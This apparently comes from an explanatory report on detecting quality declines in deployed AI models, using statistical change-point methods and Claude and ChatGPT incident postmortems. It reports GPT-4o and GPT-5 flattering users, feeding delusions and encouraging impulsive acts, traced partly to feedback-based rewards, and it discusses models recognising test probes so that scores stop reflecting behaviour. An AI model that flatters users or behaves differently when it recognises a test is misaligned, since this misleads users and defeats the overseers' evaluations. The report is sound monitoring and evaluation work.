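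A team can track how well each new version recognises probes, alongside its behaviour, for example by giving it a mixture of probes and real requests and asking it to tell them apart. The real requests should include answers from the same family of models each time, because Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a conversation affects how test-like it seems. If later versions get better at this, a steady score on the probes is no longer good evidence of steady behaviour. Building probes from real requests makes them harder to recognise, and checking randomly chosen live sessions, with users' consent, avoids most of the problem.

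### Safety tests after release

Developers publish most of their safety results when they release a model. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* points out that system cards describe a model only at launch. OpenAI responded in 2025 with a public page of safety results that it promised to update periodically. It also publishes new results when it changes some models. For example, its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026.

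Commitments to reassess a model after deployment are looser. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may take place" after deployment and can draw on monitoring and incident investigations. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy commits the company to a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. This schedule is firmer, but a company can write such a report without rerunning the original tests.

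Even three months between checks can be too long. Kirgis and colleagues tested one GPT-5 endpoint in mid-August and early October 2025, using the same 14 opening prompts and the same dated version of the grader. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good, such as feeding a user's delusions rather than questioning them, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results stayed about level over the same period, so a measurement fault is unlikely. The endpoint's name ended in "latest", so OpenAI had not promised to keep the model the same. The change was an improvement, but within two months a customer relying on the August results would have been wrong about how the model behaved, and a decline could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

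## Tracing the cause: three documented declines

An alarm is evidence that something has changed, but the cause could be in the system, its inputs or the monitor. The steps below rule out false alarms before anyone looks for a fault.

1. Run the probes again at several different hours, and judge by the new results alone.
2. Check the monitor's own software. Look for recent changes to the test machine, the tasks and the grader, and regrade some stored answers.
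3. Run the same probes on a reference system.
4. Estimate when the change began, as a range of dates.
5. List everything that the team or the provider changed in that range, including changes that seemed harmless.
6. Undo the suspected changes one at a time, and check with fresh runs that the score recovers.

If the decline is doing serious harm, the team should first restore the last version that worked. The team can then look for the cause in a copy of the faulty version that customers can't use.

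Fresh runs are necessary because alarms tend to follow unlucky results, which exaggerate the decline. Emura and Ho (2016), in *A decision theoretic approach to change point estimation*, simulated a CUSUM chart for a process whose failure rate rose from 10 to 11 per cent. When the chart raised an alarm, the failure rate calculated from results since the estimated start of the change averaged 15.4 per cent, an apparent rise of 5.4 points instead of 1.

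Suppose a team wants to know whether its system still passes 58 per cent of tasks or has fallen to 54, and it treats a score below 56 as a decline. With 350 new runs, the team will be wrong about 22 per cent of the time, and with 1,400 runs about 7 per cent. At the prices Marginlab pays for its coding tasks, 1,400 runs would cost $2,800 to $4,200.

### Estimating when the change began

A CUSUM chart provides an estimate at no extra cost, because the decline probably began just after the total last stood at zero. Emura and Ho compared this rule with a maximum likelihood estimate, which tries every possible date in turn. If x of the N tasks since a given date have failed, the failure rate since then is q = x/N, and the date's score is

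x ln(q/p₀) + (N − x) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p₀))

where p₀ is the baseline failure rate. Like the evidence in a CUSUM, the score is the logarithm of a probability ratio, here comparing a change to q on that date with no change at all. The date with the highest score is the estimate.

In the simulations, the failure rate was 10 per cent up to sample 100 and then rose. Each sample had 50 items, and the CUSUM was designed to detect a rise to 13 per cent with one false alarm per 370 samples. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

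| Failure rate after the change | Average sample at alarm | Average last zero | Average likelihood estimate | Typical error, last zero | Typical error, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 161 | 148 | 153 | 76 | 78 |
| 13% | 113 | 101 | 107 | 8 | 15 |
| 15% | 106 | 98 | 103 | 6 | 7 |
| 20% | 103 | 97 | 101 | 5 | 2 |
| 30% | 102 | 97 | 100 | 5 | 1 |

The last zero is more accurate when the decline is about as large as the chart was designed to detect. After a much larger decline, it comes a few samples too early, because the total had often risen slightly above zero by chance before the change. Wu (2004) derives a formula for this error in *Bias of estimator of change point detected by a CUSUM procedure*. After a very small decline, both estimates are nearly useless.

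Pignatiello and Samuel recommend using the likelihood estimate instead of the dates that CUSUM and EWMA charts provide. Emura and Ho found support for that advice only for large declines. They propose a weighted average of the two estimates, which was never the least accurate in their simulations.

The paper also analyses 54 samples of 50 beads each from a jewellery maker. A CUSUM raised an alarm at sample 53, although no single sample had crossed the usual limit of three standard deviations. Its running total was last zero at sample 43. The paper gives sample 50 as the likelihood estimate of when the change began, but applying its formula to its counts gives 48, with 43 almost as good. The 95 per cent interval for the weighted average runs from sample 41 to sample 53, which would mean checking nearly two weeks of changes if the samples were daily.

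All these methods assume a sudden step. If a system instead loses half a point a week, as in the earlier example, the CUSUM doesn't start to rise until week 3, so the search should begin well before the estimated date.

### Claude, August to September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes overlapping faults in the servers and software that run Claude.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Removed |
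|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for a coming version that could take in 1 million tokens | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next token | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

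At first, 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent in one hour on 31 August.

A fault that affects so few requests hardly changes an average. Suppose Sonnet 4 passes 70 per cent of tasks on the right servers and 50 per cent on the wrong ones. These rates are invented, since Anthropic didn't publish any. The last column gives the number of tasks needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, assuming the baseline is known exactly.

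| Requests on the wrong servers | Overall pass rate | Fall in points | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 69.84% | 0.16 | about 500,000 |
| 16% | 66.8% | 3.2 | about 1,300 |
| 100% | 50% | 20 | about 35 |

The last row is close to what some customers experienced. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too.

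About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, although the share of requests misrouted was low. These figures are compatible because a user who starts 45 conversations, each with a 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, has a 30 per cent chance of at least one misrouted conversation.

Anthropic admits that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". It says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can still succeed after a bad step. It also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Some of its earlier tests probably didn't pass through the faulty routing, since it promised afterwards to run quality tests continuously on "true production systems".

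Recording results separately for each group of servers would have made the misrouting much easier to find. With the invented pass rates, about 70 tasks on each group are enough to detect the 20-point gap.

The compiler fault shows how an estimated date for the start of a decline can point to the wrong cause. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its software for Google's AI chips sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and so identified different tokens as the most probable, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate fault in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. Restoring the old code removed the symptom, but the underlying fault was in a compiler (a program that translates code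 into instructions for the chip).

New runs were also unreliable evidence of this fault, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on batch size and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but restored the old code there as well.

Anthropic made a partial repair early. According to a status notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it reversed a software rollout that had degraded Opus 4.1 for some requests from 25 to 28 August, 56.5 hours in all. Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted output for five more days. Complaints spiked on 29 August because of the routing change, just after engineers had fixed a different problem.

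A chart of Sonnet 4's average score would probably have shown the decline starting in the last week of August. A team comparing that date with known changes would have found the routing change of 29 August. Undoing it would have cut the share of misrouted requests to about 0.8 per cent, but would not have fixed the original fault, which was by then more than three weeks old.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

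Faults in the harness led to the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic lists three changes and says the API was not affected.

On 4 March (3 March in an earlier account by Boris Cherny), Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of reasoning made the program look frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits, so it knowingly accepted the loss. It reversed the decision on 7 April after users objected.

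On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to save money and time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, along with a new model, Opus 4.7, it added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

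The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so tests that ran without a pause never triggered it. Many employees used a different build from the public one, and an unrelated experiment on Anthropic's servers made the bug harder to reproduce. Even in the public build, a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

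Customers can routinely use a system in a state that testers rarely reach. In a comment on Anthropic's account, Willison said he had 11 sessions open that he had left for an hour or more, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

The bug also made every turn cost more, which would have been easier to measure than a decline in quality. Providers store the processed text of a conversation for a while so that the next request costs less, and deleting the reasoning made the stored copy useless. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits unexpectedly fast. But according to VentureBeat, Anthropic had announced on the same day, 26 March, that sessions would use up their limits faster at busy hours. Users who noticed the faster usage therefore had another plausible explanation.

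Several changes also came close together in early March, when Anthropic lowered the default effort, began leaving the reasoning out of local logs and changed how long it stored conversations for reuse, all within about three days. Daily scores could not have dated the decline precisely enough to show which change caused it. Undoing changes was a more promising way to find the cause, because customers could raise the effort themselves and switch off the feature that let the model decide how long to reason.

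### What outside trackers showed

When complaints were at their height, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported a theory that users had simply become used to something that once seemed magical. An outside tracker with a fixed baseline ought to settle whether that theory is right because, unlike users' expectations, its standard doesn't change over time.

On 6 April, StanAngeloff noted in the Hacker News thread *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that Marginlab's tracker was "reporting Nominal". By then, the default effort had been medium for about a month. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives a monthly limit of ±2.3 points, so the tracker would have missed a real fall of 2 points more often than not. It also could not have detected the reasoning bug if its tasks ran without an hour's pause, as benchmark tasks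 normally do.

Another commenter in the thread suspected that Anthropic gave full quality to customers who paid per token, as the tracker might, and less to subscribers. The change to the default effort doesn't support this. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic raised the setting from medium to high on 7 April for customers with API keys too, so they had also been on medium.

*The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary from the same week, argues that pass rates can look normal while long sessions get worse. In a made-up example, an agent takes 20 steps per task, makes a mistake on 5 per cent of them and recovers from 95 per cent of its mistakes, so it passes 95 per cent of tasks. If mistakes become twice as common, it still passes 90 per cent, but the user encounters an average of two mistakes per task instead of one. Detecting that decline takes about 170 tasks using pass rates, but about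 ten by counting mistakes, if someone can recognise them reliably.

A different benchmark gave a false impression of decline. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs BridgeBench, a test for made-up answers, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent, and called this proof of a downgrade. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier test had 6 tasks and the new one 30. On the six shared tasks, the score had dropped by only 2.2 points, mostly because of a single result (VentureBeat). Checking that the two tests matched before announcing a decline would have prevented the mistake.

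The brevity instruction was practically impossible to detect from outside. It lasted four days, or 200 runs at Marginlab's rate, and the average of 200 runs has a standard error of about 3.4 points. It was also introduced with a better model, Opus 4.7. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports a baseline of about 54 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 65 for Opus 4.7, so a 3-point drop would have looked like a slightly smaller improvement. Brown sells access to competing models, which is a reason for some caution about these figures.

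Anthropic found that decline by ablation, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and rerunning its tests. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means percentage points, detecting the drop reliably from a starting score of 65 per cent takes about 3,200 runs with the line and 3,200 without it. Using the same tasks both times could reduce this to about 1,100 runs each, if the tasks have the same mix of difficulties as the earlier invented set.

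Anthropic gave no margin of error, and a team that tests many lines on many evaluations will find some drops by chance. But the same drop appeared in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing the line also had almost no downside, so fairly weak evidence was enough to justify it.

Repairs need checking too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a Reddit user who reported finding the brevity instructions still in the system prompt after their announced removal. A customer who reruns the probes after each announced fix can test whether performance has recovered, rather than relying on the company's announcement or a user's report.

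### ChatGPT, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed every formal check.

The company tested the update on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and ran safety evaluations, which mostly covered harm by malicious users. The results generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it.

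Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned with its tone than with flattery as such. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. When OpenAI had to choose, it relied on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

The measure in OpenAI's A/B test of ChatGPT was biased because people tend to rate an answer more highly when it flatters them. Testing more users would therefore have made OpenAI more certain of the wrong conclusion. More data would have revealed the misrouting of Claude, which was hard to see because the effect was small compared with random variation.

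The same bias probably helped cause the fault. During training, a model learns to produce answers that earn high scores from several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

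Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. If harm comes only from a combination, adding changes to the old version one at a time won't reveal it. When either of two faults is enough to make a task fail, undoing changes one at a time doesn't help either, because the other fault remains. A team that suspects either problem should test in both directions, starting from the old version and from the new one. It can test all eight combinations of three changes, but ten changes have 1,024 combinations, so it will have to choose which ones to test.

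OpenAI acted before it had diagnosed the cause. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

### Comparing the declines

| | Claude, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Slight from 5 August, much worse from 25 August | Steps on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April | One step on 24 and 25 April |
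| First signal | Users' reports in early August | Users' reports in early March | Testers' doubts before release |
| Time from onset to remedy | 30 days for misrouting, 3 to 18 days for the other faults | 34, 15 and 4 days | 3 days for the prompt change, 5 for the full return |
| Cause | Routing, a server setting and a compiler | A default setting, a bug and an instruction | Training changes in combination |
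| Remedy | Corrected routing and restored older code | Restored the setting, fixed the bug, removed the instruction | Changed the prompt, then restored the old model |

OpenAI was faster largely because its problem was easier to trace. One update had changed the behaviour for everyone at about the same time and in the same direction, so the update was an obvious possible cause. Anthropic's faults affected different users on different dates, and in both cases the company found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

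Faults that produce error messages are much easier to find than either kind. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records a rise in errors on 27 November 2026. The company announced that it had identified the cause at 10:34 and deployed a fix at 10:40.

The next table matches each fault with the baseline that would probably have revealed it sooner. These pairings are inferences that nobody has tested.

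| Fault | Baseline that would probably have helped |
|---|---|
| Misrouting | Pass rates for each group of live servers |
| Corrupted output | The number of characters from an alphabet that the conversation doesn't use |
| Compiler fault | How often, at temperature zero, the chosen token isn't the most probable one |
| Lower effort | Reasoning tokens per task at the default settings |
| Deleted reasoning | Success and cost on tasks that pause for more than an hour and then continue |
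| Brevity instruction | Pass rates with and without each new line, over thousands of runs |
| Flattery | How often the model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it |

The case for baseline monitoring is strongest for corrupted output and flattery. A model that is working normally almost never puts Thai characters into an English answer, so even a few would stand out. For flattery, suppose the old model gave in to the user in 10 per cent of disputes and the new one in 25 per cent. With 200 trials of each, the difference would be about four standard errors. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the real shift, but users noticed it within days, so it was presumably large.

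A baseline for reasoning tokens would have helped customers more than it helped Anthropic, which already knew it had lowered the reasoning effort. A baseline would have been least likely to help with the brevity instruction, because few customers could afford the thousands of runs needed to detect a 3-point loss.

The postmortem makes an hour-long pause an obvious condition to test, but in March it was one of countless possibilities. It is more practical to keep separate results for each server group and routinely record cost and reasoning length, because a team can do this without guessing the fault in advance.

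### Staged release, waiting and continuous tests

Both companies already used staged release when these faults got through. Anthropic deployed changes to small "canary" groups first, and OpenAI's A/B test served a similar purpose.

Testing a new version on a small group of users produces little evidence if the company relies on complaints. Suppose a service normally gets 20 complaints per 100,000 sessions and a fault doubles that number. Detecting the increase takes about 40,000 sessions with the new version. If 1 per cent of sessions use that version, the whole service has to handle 4 million sessions before the company can safely widen the release. The company needs far fewer sessions if it uses direct measures such as mistakes per task or cost per turn.

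Some faults also become serious only after the release is complete. At 0.8 per cent of requests, the misrouting would have looked harmless in almost any staged release, but a later change to a different part of the system made it severe.

In April 2026 Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for any change that might reduce intelligence. During a soak period, only a limited group gets the change for a set time, so slow faults can appear before it reaches more users. A one-hour test could not have exposed the reasoning bug, but a week with real users would have included many sessions resumed the next morning. Waiting doesn't make a measure more sensitive, though. Anthropic had tested the brevity instruction internally for several weeks and seen no decline in the evaluations it ran.

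When a company releases two changes at the same time, it can assign each to a randomly chosen half of the test group, independently of the other. A quarter of the users get both changes, a quarter get neither, and the rest get only one. The company can use everyone's results to estimate the effect of each change. It can also check whether the combination does more harm than the two separate effects added together, although measuring this with the same precision takes four times as many users.

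OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to add tests for flattery to its release process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try models early.

There is little evidence that such measures have helped. Anthropic promised continuous tests of its live servers in September 2025, and it later removed the Claude Code fault of January 2026 within two days. In April 2026 it could immediately confirm that its API and the servers behind it were working properly, which it had failed to do the previous August. Better server tests could explain this, though Anthropic doesn't say how it knew. The spring faults were in the harness, which the new tests evidently didn't cover, and the longest lasted 34 days.

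The results that Kirgis and colleagues obtained in August 2025 are discouraging for OpenAI. More than three months after the company promised to test for flattery, the GPT-5 endpoint they tested still behaved badly far more often than well. Either OpenAI's new tests didn't cover conversations as long as those in the study, or the test results didn't stop the release.

Companies now announce some problems while they are still investigating. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI posted a public notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, before it knew how the problem affected users. The notice is weak evidence that quality monitoring has improved, because "degraded performance" on a status page can also mean slow or failed requests.

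A provider could get stronger evidence by introducing known faults into a test group and timing how long its monitors take to raise an alarm. Anthropic did something similar when it ran its automated code reviewer on the code changes that had contained the reasoning bug. The reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code, but didn't find it with Opus 4.6. One known bug isn't enough to estimate how many others the reviewer would find, or how often it would flag working code.
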